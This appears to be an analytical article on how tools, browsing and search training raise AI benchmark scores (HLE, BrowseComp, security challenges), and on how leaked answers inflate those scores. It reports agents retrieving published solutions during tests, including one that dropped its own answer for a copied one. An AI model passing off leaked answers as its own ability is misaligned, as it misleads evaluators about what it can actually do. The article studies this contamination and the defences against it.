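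GPT-5 Pro had help from extra computation rather than tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a version that thinks for longer and uses parallel test-time computation. The standard GPT-5 scored 24.8%, still below 26.6%. The first standard model in the table to pass 26.6% without tools is Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a little over nine months after deep research.

Later leads were sometimes shorter. GPT-5 reached 35.2% with tools in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that without tools in November. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53% with tools in February 2026, and Mythos Preview passed that without tools in April. Mythos Preview also scored 64.7% with tools, which no model in the table had matched without tools by July. Any of these leads may have been shorter than the table shows, since a model missing from it may have caught up sooner.

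On HLE, tools have put models between two and nine months ahead of what models could do alone. This rough estimate can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because the models that caught up had better training methods as well as more computation, and their developers don't publish enough detail to separate the two. Between GPT-5 and Opus 5, the score without tools rose by 31.5 points in less than a year, which is more than any model in the table gained from tools.

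### Disputed answers in HLE

The top HLE scores with tools have barely changed since spring 2026. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in April, Opus 5 scored the same in July, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% in the autumn. Over the same period, models improved sharply on other hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but only 57.2% on HLE. The remaining HLE questions may be harder for these models, or some of the official answers may be wrong.

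In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI agents for science, argued that many of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Its researchers ran a literature-search agent on the text-only questions in those subjects and had human experts check a sample. They estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers (±3.7 percentage points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have only ever made a few atoms of that element, and it may not be a gas.

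FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected the questions. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that screening because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. They also told reviewers not to worry about fully verifying an explanation if it would take more than five minutes.

The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in biology, chemistry and health. They put the figure for the whole public test at 15.4%, and announced a version of HLE that they would keep revising. The two reviews differ on how common the errors are, but both found a substantial number. An expert's disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, because some questions depend on assumptions that specialists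 dispute.

Errors at this rate would not explain why scores have levelled off near 65%, since a perfect model could still reach about 85%, but they do affect the estimate of how much tools help. Opus 5 got 43.7% of the questions wrong without tools. If 15.4 points of that came from bad official answers, tools could have corrected only the other 28.3 points, and they removed 30% of those errors rather than 19% of all its errors. Browsing could even lower a score on the affected questions, because a model that finds the right answer in a published paper would be marked wrong, while a guess from memory might match the official answer.

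### Research mathematics and charts

HLE covers so many subjects that its average says little about where tools help. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 include two narrower exams with very different results:

| Test | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMath | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.5 | 5% |
| HLE | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Chartography | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 76% |

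ArxivMath consists of research-level mathematics problems with a definite final answer. MathArena, the group that runs it, takes the problems each month from the abstracts of new papers. Anthropic used the 49 problems from June 2026 because Opus 5's training data ended in May. The model tried each problem four times, for 196 attempts. A score of 90.8% corresponds to 178 correct answers and 91.3% to 179, so the two conditions differ by one answer, which could easily be chance.

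Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, tests how well models read values from 100 specialised types of chart, such as the survival curves in medical papers and the wind roses in weather reports. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer. With tools, Opus 5 had the image file, a container for running code, and a tool for cropping images. It did not need the web because the answer to each question was in the image.

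Suppose a model must read from a survival curve what share of patients were still alive after 18 months. It may misjudge the height of the line even if it can explain what a survival curve is. With tools, it can enlarge the relevant part of the chart and write a program to find the line. If 0% is at pixel row 400, 100% is at row 100 and the curve crosses the 18-month mark at row 220, the answer is (400 − 220) / 300, or 60%. Cropping and measuring replace a visual estimate with a calculation the model could already do.

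Chartography is therefore the clearest case here of unhobbling, in which a tool lets a model use an ability it already has. Extra computation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain. Anthropic ran the model at several levels of effort, and it scored much higher with tools even when the cost per question was the same or lower. Training may still have played a part, since a model has to learn when to crop an image and what to measure.

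Tools help least on ArxivMath because Opus 5 rarely fails those problems for lack of calculation or measurement. It solves about nine in ten by reasoning alone, and the rest presumably need an idea that it doesn't find. A program can check particular cases, but this seldom supplies the idea. HLE is in the middle because it mixes questions that a search or a calculation can settle with questions that need a long argument. Its designers also tried to exclude questions that a quick internet search could answer, which limits how much a browser can help.

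An older mathematics exam gave the opposite result. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2025 papers, o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python, and the smaller o4-mini went from 92.7% to 99.5%. Python cut o3's errors by 86% and o4-mini's by 93%. By November 2025, the exam could no longer measure further gains, at least with code allowed. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% with them.

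Many contest problems ask how many numbers or arrangements meet some condition. A student has to find a clever way to count them, but a program can often try every possibility. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer makes AIME meaningfully easier and warned against comparing scores with Python to scores without it. The AIME gains showed that the models could write and use short programs well, but they were weak evidence of progress in mathematical reasoning. Research problems usually can't be solved by trying every case, so the gain from tools almost disappears on ArxivMath.

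Two of Anthropic's other tests give mixed evidence on whether stronger models need tools less. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, such as dosage tables and quarterly accounts. Tools added 7.3 points to the score of Opus 4.8 but only 2.1 to that of Opus 5, which is much better at reading the documents directly. On BenchCAD, a model is given pictures of a machine part and has to write a program that reproduces its shape. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the two shapes overlap. Tools raised Opus 4.8 from 0.277 to 0.521 and Opus 5 from 0.366 to 0.821, so the newer model gained nearly twice as much. Tools let a model look at the shape it has produced and correct it, so a model that is better at spotting and fixing its mistakes benefits more from each attempt. Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without tools, at 0.378, but reached only 0.678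 with them.

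## Tests where browsing added little, and scores raised by leaked answers

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 switched all the tools on or off together, so they don't isolate the effect of a web browser. For the deep research system card it published in February 2025, OpenAI tested the same model on the same tasks with and without browsing, leaving the other tools in place. Browsing made little or no difference on most of these tasks. It made a large difference on one set of security challenges, but the model had often found the solutions to those online.

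### Browsing on and off

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that tests it can't see will pass. On the 477 tasks that OpenAI used, deep research scored 68% in both settings. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, in which an agent must build and train a machine-learning model. Deep research's results would have earned at least a bronze medal in 11% of the competitions in both settings.

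| Test | With browsing | Without browsing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| OpenAI job interview, multiple choice | 78% | 76% | 2 |
| Laboratory procedures, open-ended questions | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Biology, published multiple-choice questions | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, unpublished questions | 72% | 68% | 4 |

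The model did worse with browsing on two coding tests. It scored 79% with browsing and somewhat higher without it on 18 problems from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs, it completed between 46% and 49% of the jobs that involved writing code, scoring lower with browsing. These drops may be due to chance. Each of the 18 interview problems is worth 5.6 points, and OpenAI acknowledges that its method of calculating margins of error can understate the uncertainty for very small sets.

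*SealQA* (Pham et al.), a test of models that use search, shows that noisy search results can mislead even advanced reasoning models. OpenAI doesn't report how many searches its agent made during the coding tasks, so it isn't clear whether bad pages misled the agent or whether it hardly used the browser.

These results apply only to browsing. For the software tasks, the model could edit files and debug code in both settings, and for MLE-bench it had a computer on which to train models. It would presumably have done much worse without these tools. Deep research scored 20 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, and browsing can't explain the difference, since deep research scored the same without it. But OpenAI had tested o1 with a different scaffold, so some of the 20 points may have come from better tools for editing and debugging.

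Browsing probably added so little on the software tasks because the model already had the code and could run it to see what went wrong. The unpublished laboratory questions were hard to look up because OpenAI and a contractor had written them to cover knowledge that people get from hands-on experience or from asking the right specialist, and much of that isn't online. OpenAI found that browsing did help on another unpublished set of laboratory questions. Those questions and their answers had never been online, so the model must have found relevant facts rather than the answers themselves.

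OpenAI took the small differences on published tests as a sign that the model hadn't found the answers online. That is plausible, but leaked answers could have raised the score on some questions while misleading pages lowered it on others, leaving the total unchanged. To rule this out, someone has to read the records of the runs, as OpenAI did for the security challenges.

### The security challenges

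In a capture-the-flag challenge, a competitor has to recover hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable practice system. OpenAI used more than 100 published challenges at three levels of difficulty. The model had the same command-line tools with and without browsing, and OpenAI checked that every challenge could be solved without browsing.

| Level | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, browsing | Single attempt, browsing | Single attempt, browsing, leaked runs removed |
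|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

When the model had 12 attempts at each challenge, browsing raised its collegiate score by 36 points, far more than on any other test for which OpenAI's system card gives scores with and without browsing. But OpenAI examined the runs and found many in which the model had read crucial steps, or the whole solution, in accounts that earlier competitors had published. OpenAI removed every run in which the model had found such help and recalculated the single-attempt success rate, which fell by 3.8 points at high-school level, 17.8 at collegiate level and 11.9 at professional level. The recalculated rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing, and OpenAI concluded that leaked solutions were the main reason browsing had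 seemed to help.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of a leak because the model needs to find the solution only once. If it has a 10% chance of finding a published solution on each attempt, its chance of finding one within 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

Removing runs can distort a success rate in either direction. Some of the runs that found a hint would have succeeded without it, so removing them makes the model look weaker than it is. But a model may search for help mainly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining runs are the easier ones and the model looks stronger than it is. The runs without browsing avoid both problems because OpenAI didn't have to remove any of them. Their agreement with the filtered runs is better evidence for OpenAI's conclusion than the fall in the score.

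The size of the correction also depends on what counts as a leak. A full solution to the same challenge clearly counts. OpenAI says an account of a different challenge should not count, even if the model found it while looking for a solution. Partial accounts and the challenge's own source code are harder to classify.

### How answers get into a run

Researchers usually publish a test's questions and answers so that others can use and check them. People then copy the files to new sites, quote examples in papers and blog posts, or discuss the questions on forums. Some questions originally came from the web, for instance from old exam papers on study sites. An agent that searches for a distinctive phrase from a question may find a page with both the question and its answer.

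Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often three of Perplexity's agents, while answering a test question, retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They work at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE. The agents retrieved a copy on about 3.4% of questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one run, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and gave the copied answer.

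When the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Those questions make up 3.4% of HLE, so the drop is about half a point on the whole test. Most models with published HLE scores both with and without tools gained between 7 and 13 points from tools, so a leak of this size would explain only a small part of the gain. It could still change the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

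The true rate was probably higher, because the check looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the name of the test. When the team limited searches to pages older than each test, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that newer pages, possibly including leaks, had contributed. But the scores stayed well above those without search, so the agents were also finding useful information that existed before the tests did. The date filter was imperfect because it relied on information that some pages lack. GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions, including no search, so browsing added little there too.

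These rates can't be applied to other products. Han and colleagues also tried agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The team suspects those companies' page readers could not display the datasets.

### How many points leaks can add

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks anywhere on the web. The researchers ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions with search on and off. A language model then read the pages the agent had retrieved and flagged those that gave away the answer. On a set that people also checked by hand, the model caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

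Their counts give an upper limit on how much leaked answers raised the score. If 2% of the questions leaked, the leaks added at most 2 points, even if the agent would otherwise have got all those questions wrong.

| Question set | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
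| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| HLE, medical subset | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |

Search added 3 points or less on MedQA, MMLU and Medbullets, and leaked answers could account for all of that gain. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, of which leaks could explain at most about 1. Allowing for the leaks that the language model missed would make little difference.

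MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, is the only set with both a large gain and many leaks. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. If it would otherwise have scored 72.5% on them, its average without search, leaks added roughly 5 points of the 15-point gain. They could have added more if the leaked questions were harder than average, or less if the agent would have found the same facts on legitimate pages.

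Wang and colleagues say that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those whose search results contained no suspicious web address. But the answer itself leaked for only three of the 149, which could have raised the score by at most 2 points. Seeing a suspicious address did not reliably help the agent, since on two of the six sets it did worse on the questions where one appeared.

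Frequent leaks don't always raise a score much. The team also gave 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research, and for 60 of them it visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all of the leaked questions anyway.

The model may have learned some of those answers in training, since MedQA has been online for years. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for building and testing search agents, calls this internal leakage and distinguishes it from external leakage, which happens during a search. Switching off the browser prevents only the external kind. If a model has memorised the answers, its scores with and without browsing are both too high, and the small difference between them can't show how well it would do on new questions.

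### Blocklists and transcript review

The simplest defence is a blocklist of web pages that the agent may not open. Anthropic published the one it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE. It blocks any web address that contains one of the listed patterns. The patterns cover Hugging Face, the exam's own site and several homework-help sites, as well as individual papers, blog posts and a forum discussion.

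OpenAI's deep research scored 67.4% on GAIA with a single attempt at each question, compared with 63.6% for the previous best system. GAIA is a public test of real-world questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require browsing, other tools and the ability to interpret images. Because OpenAI had found the answers widely leaked online, it blocked several sites during the test. It did not publish a score without the blocklist, so the effect of the leaks is unknown. If the developers of the earlier system did not block the same sites, the real lead could be larger than 3.8 points. OpenAI also gave no score without browsing, so the result doesn't show how much browsing added.

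A blocklist works only for pages that someone has already found. Test makers try to limit leaks by requiring users to register before downloading the questions, but Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded unrestricted copies elsewhere. Some had also removed the marker text that lets AI developers recognise a test and keep it out of their training data. Models can sometimes recognise that a question belongs to a test, so they don't always find leaked answers by accident.

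More thorough filters check searches as well as pages. The filter used by Pang and colleagues blocks searches that name a test, removes suspicious results, and blocks pages on sites known to host test data. Such rules can also block legitimate material. Their filter covers GitHub repositories, which hold much of the world's software documentation as well as test answers.

Limiting an agent to trusted sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test made from PubMed articles.

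Developers therefore also check the transcript of each run afterwards. For HLE, Anthropic uses a second model to review every transcript and flag any in which the agent seems to have found the answer on a page about the exam. Confirmed cases count as wrong. In March 2026 the company applied an improved check to its BrowseComp results and corrected four scores. It marked the newly flagged answers wrong in single-agent runs, while for multi-agent runs it blocked the leaking pages and reran the flagged questions.

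| Model and set-up | First score | Corrected score | Questions flagged | Solved when run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Not run again |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Not run again |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 5 |

All four scores fell by less than one point. The agents solved 13 of the 22 questions that Anthropic reran, which suggests that marking every leaked answer wrong lowers scores too much. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, the stronger model, solved 8 of its 11 questions and Sonnet 4.6 solved 5. These corrections cover only the leaks that the original check missed, so they don't show the total amount of leakage or how high the scores would have been without defences.

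### Unpublished and newly written questions

An agent can't look up an answer that has never been online. OpenAI calls new tests with such answers its gold standard, but outsiders, who found many of the doubtful answers in HLE, can't check the questions. An agent with a browser may also leak the questions by sending words from them to a search engine. One of OpenAI's private tests asks the model to reproduce changes that employees had made to the company's own code. OpenAI ran it only with browsing off because it feared the code would leak onto the internet.

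Another approach is to keep writing new questions. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do research, favours tests built from material that appeared after a model's training ended, as the only lasting fix. The model can't have memorised the answers, but an agent can still search recent pages, so new questions protect a browsing test only if their answers are also hard to look up. For example, an agent with a browser could reach the abstracts behind the ArxivMath problems.

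Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents, with the test material removed. Evaluators could then compare agents fairly and repeat the test later. But such a collection leaves out much of what makes the live web difficult, including pages that change, disappear or contradict each other.

### Whether looking up a solution should count

At work, using an existing solution is often the right thing to do. A programmer who correctly applies a published fix has done the job, probably faster than one who works it out alone. By this reasoning, removing the runs in which an agent found a solution penalises it for doing what a sensible person would. Pang and colleagues accept that using a published solution may be fine in everyday work, but say that it makes a test invalid.

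Both positions can be right because a test score is normally used to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, and published solutions may be much rarer there. Let s be the share of tasks for which the agent finds a solution, and let b be its success rate on the rest. If it always succeeds when it finds one, its overall success rate is

s + (1 − s) × b

For the collegiate security challenges, b was about 39%, so the measured rate of 56.8% implies that s was about 29%. The same agent would succeed about 42% of the time in a job where only 5% of the problems had a published solution, and about 76% of the time in a job made up of common faults, where 60% had one. The unfiltered score is accurate only for work where solutions are about as easy to find as in the test.

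The value of a lookup also depends on what the agent finds. Adapting a fix for a similar fault takes some skill, because the agent has to judge whether the fix is sound and whether it applies, while copying an answer printed beside the exact question takes almost none. Wang and colleagues found that the Tongyi agent's provisional answers to MedQA questions were correct 8% of the time before it came across a leaked answer and 90% of the time after, although for the first figure they counted as wrong any step at which the agent had not yet given an answer.

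Evaluators can report both filtered and unfiltered scores, as OpenAI did for the security challenges. It used the unfiltered scores as an upper estimate to decide whether the model had reached its high-risk threshold, and found that it had not. It used the filtered scores to judge whether browsing had made the model more capable. Han and colleagues recommend measuring skill at finding information with tests designed for that purpose, such as BrowseComp, rather than exams that a model can often answer from what it already knows.

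## What a browser adds alone and what training to use it adds

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and developers now often quote it as a measure of how well an agent searches. A model can answer few of the questions from memory, so a high score must come mostly from searching. But an agent may search well because it has a browser, because its search engine is good, or because its developer trained it to search, and readers can't tell from a single score how much each contributed.

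### Questions written backwards

InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* explains that BrowseComp's writers started with a fact and built a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify". They usually did this by combining several characteristics that each fit a very large number of candidates.

One published example asks for the title of a paper from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The paper appeared between 2018 and 2023, its first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and its fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. A few searches are enough to check a proposed title, but finding the title without a shortcut means going through thousands of papers and looking up where their authors studied.

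The writers checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of deep research could not solve their questions. They also ran five Google searches for each question and made sure the answer was not on the first page of results. They aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes, but when people attempted 1,255 of them, they solved only 29.2% within two hours.

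An agent that beats the human score of 29.2% on BrowseComp does not necessarily have better judgement than the people tested. Much of the benchmark's difficulty is tedium, and a program can check its two-hundredth candidate as carefully as its first. InfoQ reports that OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming contests, which are a useful but incomplete test of coding ability.

A question writer who works backwards from one paper can't easily make sure that no other paper fits the same description, so some correct answers may be marked wrong because they aren't in the official key.

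### Four scores and two missing ones

OpenAI published these results with the test:

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| o1 | 9.9% | No score |
| Deep research | No score | 51.5% |

GPT-4o is the only model in the table with scores both with and without web access, which added 1.3 points, or about 16 questions. Without web access, o1 scored five times as high as GPT-4o with it, presumably because o1 could narrow down the candidates by reasoning about what it remembered.

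The 1.3 points probably understate how much a browser helped GPT-4o, because the question writers had thrown out questions it could answer with browsing, so its score was bound to be close to zero. They also filtered questions using o1 and the early version of deep research, but this evidently removed fewer of the questions those models could answer.

Deep research scored 50.9 points more than GPT-4o without browsing. Giving GPT-4o a browser raised its score by 1.3 points, and replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the score by 9.3. If these gains added up, o1 with a browser would score 11.2%. The remaining 40.3 points would come from deep research's other differences, including a newer model, its training in browsing and the much longer time it spent on each question.

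There is no good reason to expect the gains to add up, though. A model that reasons well may gain far more from a browser than GPT-4o did, because it can notice that a search has failed and think of another. If o1 with an ordinary browser would have scored 15%, the other changes added 36.5 points, but if it would have scored 40%, they added only 11.5. Testing o1 with browsing would settle this, and testing deep research without browsing would show how much its model could do from memory.

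OpenAI had also trained deep research on tasks similar to BrowseComp's. Training is therefore a likely source of much of the gain, but some of the 51.5% may reflect practice with this type of puzzle, which is posed differently from a practical question such as which heat pump to buy.

### A fixed collection in place of the live web

On the live web, evaluators can't easily separate an agent's skill from the quality of its search engine. Companies use different engines, they rarely explain how the engines rank pages, and the pages change from week to week. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, so evaluators can change the model and the search engine independently.

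To build the collection, the team gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for better ones where a clue lacked support. This left 830 questions with complete evidence. To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler searches and collected up to 100 Google results for each. The collection has 100,195 documents. For an average question, about 6 contain evidence and 76 only look relevant.

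The agents searched this collection with a retriever, the part of a search engine that finds documents for a query. One retriever, the standard method BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a language model that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so it can match "physician" with "doctor", which BM25 can't. With either one, the agent saw the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents.

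| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Search-R1 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 | 0.9 |

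This grid has a score for every combination of model and retriever, so the gain can be split between the two, which isn't possible with OpenAI's four scores. GPT-4.1 with BM25 scored 14.6% and GPT-5 with the better retriever scored 70.1%, a difference of 55.5 points. Upgrading the retriever first adds 20.8 points, and upgrading the model then adds 34.7. If the model is upgraded first, it adds 41.3 points and the retriever adds 14.2. The better retriever accounts for 26% to 38% of the difference, depending on the order, and the better model accounts for the rest.

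Each improvement's share of the gain depends on which is counted first, because the two overlap. A persistent agent eventually finds some of the documents that a better retriever would have returned immediately. When BM25 searched with the full text of each question, its top 1,000 results contained only 13.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5, using the same retriever, found 61.7% of them by breaking the questions up and choosing its own search terms, with about 23 searches per question and five results per search.

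The part of the gain that comes from the model reflects how much work it does as well as how it was trained. GPT-5 made more than twice as many searches as GPT-4.1, and extra work improves scores even when the model stays the same. With the better retriever, gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% at low effort and 42.9% at high effort.

### Finding the page and reading it

Chen and colleagues also gave the models the evidence documents directly, without a search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, compared with 10.4% when it searched with the better retriever. In about a third of its remaining errors, the documents overflowed its context window.

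If a tool helps by supplying missing facts, a model without it should do well when the right documents are in its prompt. Both models passed this test easily. Yet both had mostly failed when they had a working search tool and a collection containing every fact they needed. They could read the evidence but usually could not find it. However, giving a model the right documents also removes nearly 100,000 wrong ones, and deciding which documents matter is a large part of the reasoning in these questions.

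In another experiment, the team gave the models a tool for opening a whole document instead of seeing only its first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1 opened 1.85 documents per question, and its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B opened only about one document for every four questions and gained 1.3 points.

Search-R1 shows that training a model to search isn't always enough. Its developers used reinforcement learning to improve its searching, but with BM25 it scored 3.86%, almost the same as Qwen3-32B without that training. The comparison is loose because the two may not have started from the same version of Qwen. But Search-R1 had not learned to keep searching. It made fewer than two searches per question, which is far too few for BrowseComp.

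*CAFE* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus before training, 5.3% after imitating examples, and 7.7% after a form of reinforcement learning that also gave it feedback on its whole search. The questions needed much longer searches than the model had practised, and even after training it failed on more than nine in ten of them.

A fixed collection also has drawbacks. The 830 questions are those for which o3 and the students could assemble the evidence, so they may be easier than the 436 left out and may favour o3 and related models. The collection is also much smaller than the web. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by enlarging it to 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, which narrowed the gap between the retrievers from 6.9 to 1.7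 percentage points. They tested only Qwen3-32B and Search-R1 this way, so we don't know how much a larger collection would affect GPT-5.

*CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses 553 million documents from ClimbMix, a collection of web text that others built for a different purpose. This version keeps a question only if those documents support every step needed to answer it.

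### The same tools before and after training

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, has tested two of its open research agents before and after training, with the same tools each time.

The earlier agent, DR Tulu, started from Qwen3-8B. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 38.6 over seven tests with Ai2's search tools but no further training, 56.0 after learning to imitate examples of good research, and then 63.7 after reinforcement learning. Training therefore added 25.1 points to a model that could already search, and more than two thirds of that gain came from imitation.

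The effect of training varied widely across the seven tests. The score rose from 5.9 to 52.8 on one, but only from 70.5 to 75.9 on another. Training adds little when a few obvious searches are enough.

Ai2 released the successor on 1 December 2026. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, started from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), and used only reinforcement learning. They compared three conditions:

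| Condition | Average accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.5% |
| Training with live web search | 35.4% |
| Training with simulated search | 38.2% |

The averages cover the three areas in which the team trained its agents: general web search, finance and science. Agents in all three conditions used the live web during the test, including those that had practised on a simulated one. The team describes the two kinds of training as equally good and does not present the 2.8-point difference as an advantage for simulation.

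With the web available throughout, training added between 8 and 11 points. This is much less than the 40 points left unexplained in OpenAI's deep research results, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI also changed the model, and Qwen3.5-4B may already have had some practice with tools before Ai2 started. The 27.5% also includes whatever the web itself contributed, and the comparison has no condition without search to measure that.

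The finished agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, trained in all three areas in turn. It averages 49.3 over a separate set of ten tests, within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times its size. On tests of this kind, practice at searching made up for that difference in size. The size ratio isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because model size is only one part of training computation and the small model had trained for this sort of task.

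The agent described in Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2* has two simple tools: a search tool and a terminal where it can look through a page's raw text with ordinary commands. It scores 44.6% on BrowseComp, not far below the 51.5% that OpenAI's agent scored in April 2025.

### Training stages in an open model

OpenAI published little about how it trained deep research, but Alibaba was more open about Tongyi DeepResearch, whose model anyone can download. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. The agent alternates between thoughts and tool requests, a pattern called ReAct, and can search the web, open pages, run Python, search Google Scholar and read files. Alibaba kept this scaffold simple because it expected better models to make elaborate scaffolds obsolete.

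The training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue ordinary text and little else. Text from the web contains few records of anyone planning a search, reading the results and revising the plan. If reinforcement learning came next, the model would have to learn at the same time what an agent does and how to do it well. Alibaba therefore added a stage it calls agentic mid-training before reinforcement learning.

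In mid-training the model still learns by predicting the next token, but much of the text consists of artificial examples of agents at work. Other language models write the questions, break them into parts, choose the first actions and reason through the results. Software filters out the poor examples. Alibaba also turned existing runs into decision-making exercises by listing other actions the agent could have taken at each step. The examples are up to 32,000 tokens long at first and up to 128,000 later. The training data also includes some ordinary text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities.

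Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model to imitate complete, carefully selected runs. This makes its behaviour reliable. Reinforcement learning on research questions with known answers then lets the model discover working approaches that it wouldn't find by imitation alone.

Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp and 32.9% on HLE after all of these stages. DR-Tulu2-4B later scored slightly higher on BrowseComp with about an eighth of the parameters and only reinforcement learning. However, it started from a newer model that was already fully trained and may have learned some of the same things during that earlier training.

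### Practising on a simulated web

Training a research agent with reinforcement learning takes many searches. A single attempt at a research task often involves more than 100, and Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* estimates that one training run can generate about 10 million. Commercial search services charge for each query and limit how many a customer can send per second. Past a certain point, adding processors doesn't speed up training because the agents are waiting for search results.

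Developers therefore build a substitute for the web on their own machines. Ai2's system, DR-Anything, starts with a collection of documents and a set of seeds, such as company names. If the documents are company filings, a research agent might take one name, explore the filings and find that the company sold its shipping division to repay a loan. The agent then writes a question that describes the sale without naming the company, along with a rule for grading the answer.

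The system then predicts what an agent would search for when trying to answer that question, runs those searches once on the real web, and saves the pages. Some pages help and others are distractions, as on the real web. Goodtech reports that a BM25 index makes the saved pages searchable. The agent can then run any number of searches during training without querying an outside search service.

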